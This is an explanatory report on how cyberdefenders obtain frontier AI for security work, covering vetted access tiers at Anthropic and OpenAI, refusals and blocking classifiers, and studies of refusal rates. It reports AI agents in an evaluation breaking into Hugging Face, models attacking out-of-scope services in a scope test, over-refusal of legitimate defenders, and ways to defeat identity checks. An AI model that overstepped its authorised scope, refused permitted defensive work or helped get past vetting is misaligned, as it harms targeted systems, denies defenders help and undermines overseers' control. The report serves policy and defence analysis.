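# How cyberdefenders get access to frontier AI: managed services and in-house builds

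## What defenders need from frontier AI and the ways to get it

Cyberdefenders protect computer systems against intruders. Some work inside a company or public body, some work for security firms, and others maintain open-source software in their spare time. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models available at a given time, can now do a good part of this work. They can find a flaw in software, prove that an attacker could exploit it, and write the repair. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company rated its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

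Attackers want the same abilities, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, block much of this work by default. A defender can ask a developer for looser limits, hire a security firm that already has them, or build its own system. In-house systems often use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

In 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security work, to examine V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript in web pages. The model found a flaw in V8's optimising compiler, which turns JavaScript into fast machine instructions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to integers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If a program then used that number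 as a position in an array, the compiler could wrongly treat the position as inside the array and omit the usual check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the array.

After discovery, proving a flaw means writing a small program that triggers it and shows what an attacker would gain. A full proof here required a second flaw, because V8 confines its memory in a sandbox, and GPT-5.6-Cyber found that one too. OpenAI's researchers checked the results and reported them privately to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw, now catalogued as CVE-2026-15903.

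OpenAI does not describe how anyone tested the patch. Normally, a tester runs the proof against the patched software, where it should fail, and then runs the software's ordinary tests to check that nothing else broke. Defenders therefore need the proof both for triage (sorting reported flaws into real and false, urgent and minor) and for checking the patch.

An attacker targeting Chrome users would make nearly the same requests, up to the point where OpenAI wrote to Google. They would ask the model to look for memory errors in V8, write code that triggers a specific error, and find a way out of the sandbox. Even the patch is useful to an attacker, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then target people who have not updated. The overlap extends well beyond finding flaws. Scale Labs, the research arm of the AI data company Scale AI, lists analyzing malware, studying exploits,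 scanning one's own network and taking apart attackers' tools among defenders' routine tasks. Security work that helps both attackers and defenders is called dual-use.

Developers' default settings tend to restrict the work of proving that a flaw is real. The standard version of Astra reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026 version) says that the general models will look for vulnerabilities in users' own source code and patch known issues, but that safety checks may interrupt malware analysis or the validation of exploits. A defender with an ordinary account can therefore get a list of suspected flaws, and some patches, without a dependable way to show which flaws are real.

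### Refusals and blocking classifiers

Two mechanisms can stop a request. In a refusal, the model declines the request in ordinary text, as it was trained to do. A blocking classifier is a separate automatic check that stops any request or answer it classifies as dangerous, whatever the main model would have done.

What the user sees in the second case varies. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed requests flagged by its classifiers to an older, weaker model and notified the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Security practitioner Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, shows a different response, an error message from the software with a link to apply for an exemption.

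In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided blocked work into two categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stay blocked for everyone who applies through the ordinary form. Anthropic unblocks high-risk dual uses, such as exploiting a vulnerability, for defenders it approves. Its *Usage Policy* states that being blocked does not by itself indicate a violation.

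A developer can switch off a classifier for one approved account, while a refusal is trained into the model and is harder to remove. Training can also make refusals adjustable. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra refuses a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk. In August, OpenAI tested classifiers and trained refusals with a set of advanced requests, including exploit chains, ways to bypass a login and ways to gain higher privileges on a machine. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model at the time, answered 1.5% of them with both layers in place and 2.0% with the classifiers off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on the same model but trained to refuse less, answered 95.0%.

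OpenAI reported these figures from its own test, and the requests in it are at the far offensive end of security work. One published example is a request for a tool that gets past the Mac's password prompts and decrypts Chrome's stored cookies, which is what someone stealing login sessions would want. The test does not measure how much approved defenders gain in code review or incident response, where the classifiers may be the main obstacle. For a team that develops exploits, though, an approval that lifts only the classifiers made almost no difference on this model.

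### How often models turned defenders away

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports that models refused 12.2% of student defenders' questions overall at a US competition, and were about 1.9 times as likely to refuse when the students said they had permission. *Why AI Defense Has to Become Autonomous*, a post by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring tools, cites the paper but gives these figures as about 70% and 2.7 times. The paper does report a ratio of 2.72, but for questions that used offensive vocabulary.

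The data come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. More than 200 colleges took part in the 2025 season, according to UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*, though the study does not give the year of its prompts. The researchers analysed 2,390 conversations with three models from 2024, each consisting of one question and one answer.

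| Conversations | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (open-weight) | 6.6% |
| With offensive words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
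| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

So the post is right that explaining one's authorisation did not help. Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons: the explanation may mark a request as sensitive, and attackers pose as security researchers so often that models may have learned to associate that claim with attacks. When they rewrote the authorised prompts without the authorisation, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they don't report rerunning the unchanged prompts, and a model's answers can vary between runs, so chance may account for part of the fall.

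Some of the results are based on few cases. The published rates imply that only a little over a hundred conversations contained offensive vocabulary, and that a similar number contained a statement of authorisation. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for prompts with both, comes from about ten conversations.

The vocabulary result also needs care. The abstract says it compares prompts containing offensive words with "semantically equivalent" neutral ones, but the analysis compares different prompts written by students, and those who used the word "exploit" may have been asking for riskier things. The paper's follow-up analysis supports this explanation. It used simple predictors to guess which prompts a model would refuse, scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor based only on offensive words and authorisation scored 0.57, while one based on a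 numerical representation of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.83. The models were apparently reacting to how close a request came to harmful material in general, and defenders' requests routinely come close.

A program counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm unable to". Three authors read 200 answers and found refusals in 35%, while the program found them in 50%, so they conclude that their rates are upper bounds. The sample doesn't quite support that conclusion, because the program flagged half of its answers but only 12.2% of the full set. The agreement figures imply that about a third of the flagged answers were not refusals and that one in twenty of the unflagged answers were. Over the full set, those errors would roughly cancel out.

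All three models are now old, and the percentages do not apply to their successors, but defenders have continued to complain about refusals. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across frontier models.

The clearest case came in July, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff wanted to use AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the hosted models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. Fortune (2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ran it on their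 own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI models taking part in a hacking evaluation. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, so the responders were working under tighter limits than the attackers.

Developers have since narrowed their blocks somewhat. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, though it still blocked some harmless work on purpose. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests.

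Researchers disagree about what a better rule would be. Campbell and colleagues want models to reason about a user's intent and authority. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging the request itself by how much it would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it helps defence, how often legitimate users need it and how technically complex it is. This avoids trusting a claim that anybody can type, but the V8 requests would score high on both harm and benefit, so someone would still have to decide whether to allow them. In vetted access programmes, a developer loosens cyber safeguards for approved defenders. The developer checks the person or organisation beforehand and attaches the permission to the account, so the model doesn't have to decide during the conversation whether to trust the user.

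### The range of routes

The routes differ in who operates the model and in which safeguards remain.

| Route | Who operates the model | Safeguards on dual-use work |
|---|---|---|
| General model | The defender, on an ordinary account | Refusals and classifiers in full |
| Vetted access programme | The defender, on an approved account | Loosened as far as the approval goes |
| Security firm with access | The firm's staff | Loosened for the firm |
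| Own harness on a rented model | The defender's software, over a developer's or cloud provider's connection | Those of the account behind it |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | The defender, on machines it controls | Refusals left from training, plus any checks the defender adds |
| Model trained for the purpose | Its developer's approved users, or a defender that trains its own | Refusals trained down for security work |

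When a security firm provides a managed security service, its customer never uses the model directly. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the firm's staff write the prompts and review the output, and the customer receives only finished results, such as a report or corrected code. OpenAI also invites security companies to build its models into their own offerings.

A defender's setup is in-house if the team writes its own harness, the software that gives a model tools, tasks, a test environment and checks on its results. The model can still run on a developer's computers, but pasting code into a chat window doesn't count as an in-house build. A rented model's safeguards still apply inside the harness, so a team using an ordinary account will stall at the proof step, just as an analyst using a chat window does.

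With a self-hosted model, no outside classifier can block a defender's requests, and sensitive data can stay on the defender's own systems. Keeping data in-house mattered to Hugging Face because its log referred to stolen credentials. The drawback is that self-hosted models are somewhat behind the frontier. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

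A model trained for cybersecurity is not better at every security task. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat the general GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark for turning known flaws into exploits, but it did worse on OpenAI's test of finding and reporting flaws. OpenAI attributes the weaker result to shorter, less detailed reports. Many teams will benefit mostly from having fewer requests refused.

Defenders can combine routes. Hugging Face was already using language models to sort its security alerts before the break-in. For the forensics, it tried hosted models, then moved to a self-hosted one, and it also brought in outside specialists. It advises others to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident. Managed services often combine routes too, with the firm running its own harness on a model it reaches through vetted access.

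### Differential access

In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed a way for developers to decide who gets such capabilities. It uses the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI with advanced cyber skills so that defenders gain an advantage over attackers. It describes three approaches, with stricter ones for more dangerous models.

- **Promote access** suits lower-risk capabilities, such as those that open models already offer. The developer makes them widely available and encourages defenders to adopt them, for instance with early access or money.
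- **Manage access** covers the middle. The developer checks identities and sets up tiers, so that a security researcher might get help with a proof-of-concept exploit but not with a detailed plan of attack on a named target.
- **Deny by default** is for capabilities that would hand a small criminal group the powers of a state. Only a few defenders get in, under close monitoring, or the developer runs the model itself and gives them the benefit as a service.

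To choose between them, a developer first rates the model on a 0-to-6 scale that IAPS adapts from the UK's AI Security Institute (0 is no skill and 6 is the skill of a well-resourced state). The model's rating is its highest score in any area, so mediocre reconnaissance doesn't lower the rating of a model that excels at exploits. The developer then considers how securely a given defender could use the model and how much others depend on that defender.

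All three approaches, including the strictest, give defenders priority. IAPS's reason is that attackers may steal a restricted model, develop their own or use an open one just behind the frontier. Defenders who were shut out would then face an ability they have never worked with, which IAPS calls an "offensive overhang." On this view, restricting a model delays attackers, and how much that helps depends on what defenders do in the meantime. CAISI's comparison suggests the delay may be short, since only four months separate Opus 4.6 from an open-weight model with similar cyber abilities.

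Developers can also use these approaches one after another, or together on the same model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders and infrastructure providers in April 2026, then released a model of the same class to the public in June with classifiers around it. OpenAI let everyone use Astra for code review and patching, but gave a small group of testers its advanced security abilities first.

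IAPS concedes that tiers take a lot of work to run and can widen the gap between rich and poor organisations. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are frequent targets and often cannot afford even basic security tools, let alone meet strict entry conditions. IAPS therefore proposes favouring software suppliers and security service firms, whose work protects many others, so the weakest defenders would mostly get frontier AI through these companies.

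## How vetted access programmes are organised

Anthropic and OpenAI both run vetted access programmes with published tiers, each with its own permitted work, models and requirements. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 as a pilot in which individuals who proved their identity were blocked less often. Anthropic's began in April, when it gave an unreleased model to only about 50 organisations. By December an independent researcher could apply to use Anthropic's newest models with loosened safeguards, but could not get the same access from OpenAI.

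### From Project Glasswing to three tiers

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it had no plans to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model's security skills came from its general strength in coding and reasoning. Anthropic gave eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, access to look for weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access for the same purpose.

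In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations whose code many others depend on. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

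A week later Glasswing's members moved to Mythos 5. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5, with the standard safeguards lifted.

Defenders outside Glasswing could apply to the first Cyber Verification Program, a free scheme for professionals whose dual-use work Anthropic's safeguards were interrupting. It had a single level of access and covered the Opus and Sonnet models but not Mythos. In August Anthropic gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5 by building it into its code-scanning product. Anthropic also promised a larger verification programme in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

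That programme arrived on 6 October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set out three tiers, all of which include Mythos, and Glasswing's members were to move to the highest, Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier face a stricter test. They must show they have authority to run high-risk offensive tests on systems such as power grids, and according to Anthropic's help page, operating such a system isn't enough. So a water company that joined Glasswing in June gets Specialized Access, but an identical company applying today probably wouldn't.

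On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which offers frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research to the people who protect industrial control systems. The company also began offering open-source projects free scans, so maintainers can get findings without running a model themselves.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI's February pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, checked individuals' identities automatically. Teams that needed more permissive models could get them only by invitation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026).

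On 14 April, a week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, the first of four security models it released in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the model refused fewer requests than the ordinary GPT-5.4 and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers could use it. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that US government agencies did not yet have access, though OpenAI gave the model to the US and UK government bodies that evaluate AI models.

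GPT-5.5-Cyber followed in May as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue loosened the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red gave access to the models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### The tiers in December 2026

The table is based on Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages as they stood at the start of December. In a penetration test, someone tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. A red team does this more broadly, imitating a real adversary to find an organisation's weaknesses. The API lets a customer's own software send requests to a model.

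| Tier | Permitted work | Who may apply | Models with loosened safeguards | Seat limit | Still forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules to detect attacks, triaging and validating flaws | Organisations and individuals on any paid plan | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | None by default | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial of service, physical damage, extortion, election interference, anything with stated malicious intent |
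| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, exploit development, building offensive tools | Organisations on Enterprise or API accounts | Same | 75 | Same |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations on Enterprise or API accounts | Same | 25 | Same |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Triage, code review, malware analysis, incident response, checking patches | Organisations, governments, individuals aged 18 or over | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | None stated | Work with malicious intent, without authorisation or beyond it; use for customers |
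| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced authorised security assessments, controlled vulnerability research | Organisations | Those under Blue, plus GPT-6 Astra, the GPT-6.1 and 6.2 models and GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | None stated | Same as Blue |

Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies only the safeguards. At OpenAI the tier also determines which models get looser safeguards, and Blue has not kept up with the newer models. When Blue began in August, it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's main general model. Blue still loosens the safeguards on that model, but Blue users get the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as the general public. On the original GPT-6 Astra, Blue changes the safeguards only inside an organisation that also has Red. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, reported in early November that OpenAI was extending early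 Astra access through Blue to more organisations and to individual researchers. At the end of the month, the help page still listed standard safeguards for them.

Anthropic and OpenAI also use different principles to decide what work to forbid. Anthropic bans certain acts outright. Its rule against denial-of-service attacks, read literally, stops a bank at any access tier from using Claude to flood its own website with traffic as a test. OpenAI's policy depends mostly on intent and permission, so it would allow the same test if the bank had authorised it, although the model might still refuse.

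Both companies have revised their terms since launch. On its late-October page, Anthropic promised all applicants a decision or a request for more information within seven business days. By early December the target was two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, and Anthropic warned that high demand was slowing Red Team reviews. Specialized Access had no target, because Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

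In October, Anthropic listed finding vulnerabilities in one's own source code among the tasks its general models would do for anyone. The December list includes code review, patching and sorting alerts, but not that task. Anthropic may only have shortened the text, but a team that relies on a general model for this work should test whether the model will still do it.

OpenAI has narrowed access to Red. The August launch post offered both Red and Blue to approved individuals and organisations. Individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. OpenAI has also closed GPT-5.5-Cyber to new users and will remove it from the API on 1 February 2027, so teams that built their harness around it have to switch models by then.

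### Relaxing the checks or training the model

A developer can loosen safeguards by relaxing the checks around a general model or by training a version of the model that refuses less. OpenAI published an example of each in May, using a known flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When an ordinary user asked GPT-5.5 for a working exploit, they saw a warning that the chat had been flagged or got an offer of safer help, such as a version scanner. For a user with Trusted Access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

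The next request was to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declined and suggested a check that didn't involve exploitation. GPT-5.5-Cyber ran the exploit and retrieved system information from the target, a test service. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says the company trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5.

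In OpenAI's August test of advanced cyber requests, GPT-5.6 Sol under Blue answered 2.0%, GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Approval for a security model therefore did not guarantee an answer. Researchers with access to GPT-5.5-Cyber had complained of persistent refusals, and OpenAI trained its successor partly in response.

The test counts responses and doesn't check whether the code in them works. It also understates what a general model can do with Blue access. OpenAI ran a separate benchmark, ExploitBench, in which an agent must turn a flaw in Chrome's V8 into a full exploit while the sandbox and other protections stay on. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access, which had answered 2.0% of the advanced requests, performed best under the standard limit of 300 turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber narrowed the gap when OpenAI doubled the limit.

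OpenAI doesn't explain why the model refused nearly every request in one test but developed exploits in the other. One likely reason is that ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and a contained place to work, while OpenAI's published sample from the refusal test is a request, with no context, for a tool that steals browser cookies. If so, a Blue user with a well-defined task in a test environment may get much more help than the 2.0% figure suggests.

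A high score also does not show good judgement, because the test includes no requests that the model should refuse. A model that answers 95.0% of the test's requests would presumably do the same for a thief using an approved defender's account. Training a model to comply therefore makes it more important to check who is using it. OpenAI began requiring hardware security keys for all individual Daybreak accounts in September.

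Developers can combine the two methods. OpenAI's Red tier was originally for specially trained models, but it now also reduces refusals on the company's newest general models. Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its existing models by tier, and it warns approved users that the models may still refuse permitted work and that classifiers may block it.

### GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI released its fourth security model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November. According to *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is for finding and validating exploitable flaws and developing fixes, and is trained to stay within its authorised scope, meaning the systems and actions that someone with authority over them has permitted.

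Red members need separate approval to use the model, and OpenAI verifies their security setup first. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small group of Red customers got the model at launch, because of concern that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks if misused. OpenAI said the model would reach all Red customers in the following weeks. At the end of November, separate approval was still required.

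GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an exploit that runs an attacker's code. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux flaws and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness.

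These figures compare the new model with the previous generation. A Red customer deciding whether to apply would want a comparison with Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on and whose restrictions Red already loosens. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks. Irregular, an AI security lab that also tested both models, found them broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber was stronger. According to Riley, neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

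GPT-6 Cyber's larger improvement may be that it stays within scope more reliably. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard assignment in an environment where the supporting services are easy to hack. Attacking any of those services counts as leaving the scope. Without safety instructions, GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked them in 5.51% of runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber when it was given safety instructions.

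Without instructions, a team running 10,000 such tasks could still expect about seven violations. The test also covers only one temptation, an easy target next to a hard one. A tester can leave the authorised scope in other ways, such as by misreading which addresses belong to the client.

### From approval to a working request

On most business accounts, approval takes effect only when an administrator assigns it to particular users. Suppose Anthropic has approved a bank's ten-person red team for Red Team Access through the API. In Claude Console, the site where API customers manage their accounts, an administrator creates a workspace with its own users and settings, because the organisation's default workspace can't have this access. The administrator then adds the testers, opens the page for the tier and turns on access for the workspace. Red Team Access also requires the workspace to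 have API keys turned off, since these passwords, which programs use to identify themselves, are easy to leak. Access stays inactive until the workspace meets every requirement.

Every administrator of the organisation takes up a seat, which leaves fewer for testers. If the bank has 30 administrators and ten testers, it uses 40 of its 75 seats. In Specialized Access, where the limit is 25, the administrators alone would exceed it. An organisation that exceeds its limit loses programme access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

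On Claude Enterprise, the administrator can grant access only to custom roles, not built-in ones. On individual and Team plans, access turns on automatically, and Team plans can't exclude individual users. Customers who use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Amazon's cloud must also link that account, and Mythos becomes available there about five business days after approval. For now, most applicants can't get access through Amazon Bedrock, one of Amazon's two channels, because it doesn't yet support the human review of safety flags that the programme normally requires.

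OpenAI adds a step. An owner first enables Daybreak for chosen users in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, or for a non-default API project. Someone must then turn on the reduced refusals for the request itself. The Codex app has a switch for this, which is off by default.

In the API, the customer's program specifies the tier and the model in separate fields. A program that requests GPT-6.2 Astra under the Red tier gets Astra with fewer refusals. To use the security model, GPT-6 Cyber, the program must request it by name from an internet address that the organisation has put on an approved list.

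The switch lets a tester keep the standard safeguards for ordinary work. But a tester who forgets to turn it on gets the same refusals as someone with no approval, and may conclude that the approval failed. The first step in OpenAI's instructions for API problems is likewise to check whether an owner has enabled the tier for the project the tester is using.

### Using the access to serve customers

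Basic approval from either company covers only internal work, though Anthropic's also includes independent bug bounty research, in which people earn rewards for finding flaws in other companies' products under published rules. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs another approval for each service or product. Anthropic divides these into three kinds by how directly the customer can access the model.

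- In a **managed service**, only the firm's staff use Claude, and the customer receives finished results.
- In a **constrained product**, customers use something built on Claude but can't direct the model or see its raw output. A scanner that a customer can start and configure could qualify if it returned processed findings.
- An **unconstrained product** is any other product for customers, such as an assistant that analysts can question in their own words.

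In late October Anthropic was taking applications only for managed services. By early December it was also taking them for constrained products, but only for work at the Defense Access level and with data retention on, meaning that Anthropic stores prompts and answers. A firm can't yet sell an unconstrained product through the programme. Reviews take about a week. Anthropic may remove a firm that serves customers without approval.

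Customers with their own approval can prompt the model inside another company's software. Some coding tools and other platforms built on Claude can link a customer's account to the programme. The customer gets an enrolment link from the platform and applies to Anthropic for Defense Access or Red Team Access. Anthropic then vets the people who write the prompts, as it would if they used Claude directly.

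OpenAI forbids ordinary Daybreak members from using their access for customers, and directs firms that want to do so to its partner programme. The partners include large consultancies such as Accenture and KPMG, specialist testers such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, and makers of security products such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare. They may use the models in products, managed services and individual engagements, under Blue or Red depending on the work. According to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), access stays with the partner, and the partner reviews findings before anyone acts on them.

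In its announcement, OpenAI says that safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work, but it doesn't distinguish constrained from unconstrained products. The partner's agreement with OpenAI therefore presumably determines what a customer may type or read. A buyer comparing two services built on OpenAI's models would have to ask each firm what it allows.

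### Google and Microsoft

Google also gave vetted cyberdefenders first access to its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon when it launched the model in September, Riley reported. Google and Microsoft resell access to Anthropic's models, and defenders can use the Cyber Verification Program through either company's cloud, but Anthropic handles the application and sets the tier. Both companies were among Glasswing's first partners, so they have been using restricted models on their own software since April.

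### A small first group or wide verified access

Anthropic said it limited Mythos Preview to a small group because the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and because it needed better safeguards before releasing such a model widely. Until then, access would go to organisations whose software many others rely on, so that each fix protected as many people as possible. Anthropic always presented the restriction as temporary. In June it expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, and wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access.

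In April, OpenAI called its principle "democratized access" and said it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it could increasingly automate and apply to large and small defenders alike. It argued that a model's danger depends partly on who uses it. It also argued that existing models already help attackers, so defenders shouldn't have to wait. According to Axios, Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

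OpenAI and Anthropic differed less in practice than their stated positions suggested. OpenAI wanted broad access to general models with adjusted safeguards, but it limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to a vetted group from launch, much as Anthropic had limited Mythos. Since then, each company has moved towards the other's approach. Anthropic lets individuals apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI offers reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra only to organisations with Red access, and GPT-6 Cyber only to a selected few of them.

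On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built protections strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. A week later, Fable 5 was publicly available. An imprecise safeguard made this possible. Anthropic had said that protections needed to be both strong and precise, but in October it described its general models as blocking "most cyber work". The Cyber Verification Program makes up for some of this imprecision by checking people in advance.

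O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that a restricted release gives large vendors a useful head start. But he objects that those vendors depend on open-source projects, whose maintainers have no corporate security budget and must deal with whatever automated tools find in their code. Restricting access doesn't make that code any safer for when similar models become widely available.

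The objection fits GPT-6 Cyber, which individual maintainers can't apply for. It applies less to the programmes as a whole, because maintainers can apply for Defense Access or Blue, and Anthropic offers their projects free scans. However, a volunteer working alone can't get Red Team Access, the lowest Anthropic tier that lists exploit development. A maintainer with Defense Access can check whether a reported flaw is real, but only an approved organisation can build a full exploit to show how much damage the flaw could do.

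## Checking who the applicant is and what they intend

Applicants to either company's programme must first prove who they are, and higher tiers involve more checks. For Defense Access, Anthropic requires proof of identity, a description of the applicant's security work, basic security controls and agreement to its terms. Red Team Access also requires evidence of competence and of permission to run tests. OpenAI publishes less about its criteria. It considers identity, risk, the intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval.

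*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a similar pattern for AI in general. Anyone could use the systems in the lowest tier anonymously, while only vetted organisations could use those in the highest tier, and only for vetted purposes.

### Identity

Someone who applies to Anthropic as an individual shows a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company doesn't accept photocopies, screenshots, temporary paper IDs or digital driving licences. Someone applying on behalf of an organisation goes through the same steps and also enters the organisation's legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an identity-checking company, runs the process and keeps the images. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal.

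OpenAI uses Persona for organisations too. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the organisation's account applies, and Persona may then email the organisation's contact person to carry out a business check. OpenAI then runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks", which it doesn't describe. Since both developers rely on Persona, a forgery that gets past its system might work at both.

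A successful check shows that the document looks genuine and that its holder resembles the photo, or that a company with that registration number exists. It can't show what the applicant intends to do, or who will be using the account a week later. An attacker could combine a stolen passport with an AI-generated face, pay someone to pass the check and hand over the account, or register a company just to pass the check.

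Each of these tricks takes money or effort for every new account, so identity checks work best against people who need a lot of accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI labs had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. The figure appears in *KYC in the LLM Era*, a blog post by Didit, a company that sells identity checks. (KYC means "know your customer", the term banks use for such checks.) Anthropic introduced passport-and-selfie checks two months after its report. Finding 24,000 people with passports would have been far harder than opening 24,000 ordinary accounts, but a criminal group that needs one approved account has to find only one such person.

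Some honest applicants fail because their country issues no ID that the system accepts, or because they have only a digital or temporary document. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym have to reveal their legal name. OpenAI also rejects anyone under 18, regardless of their record as a bug hunter.

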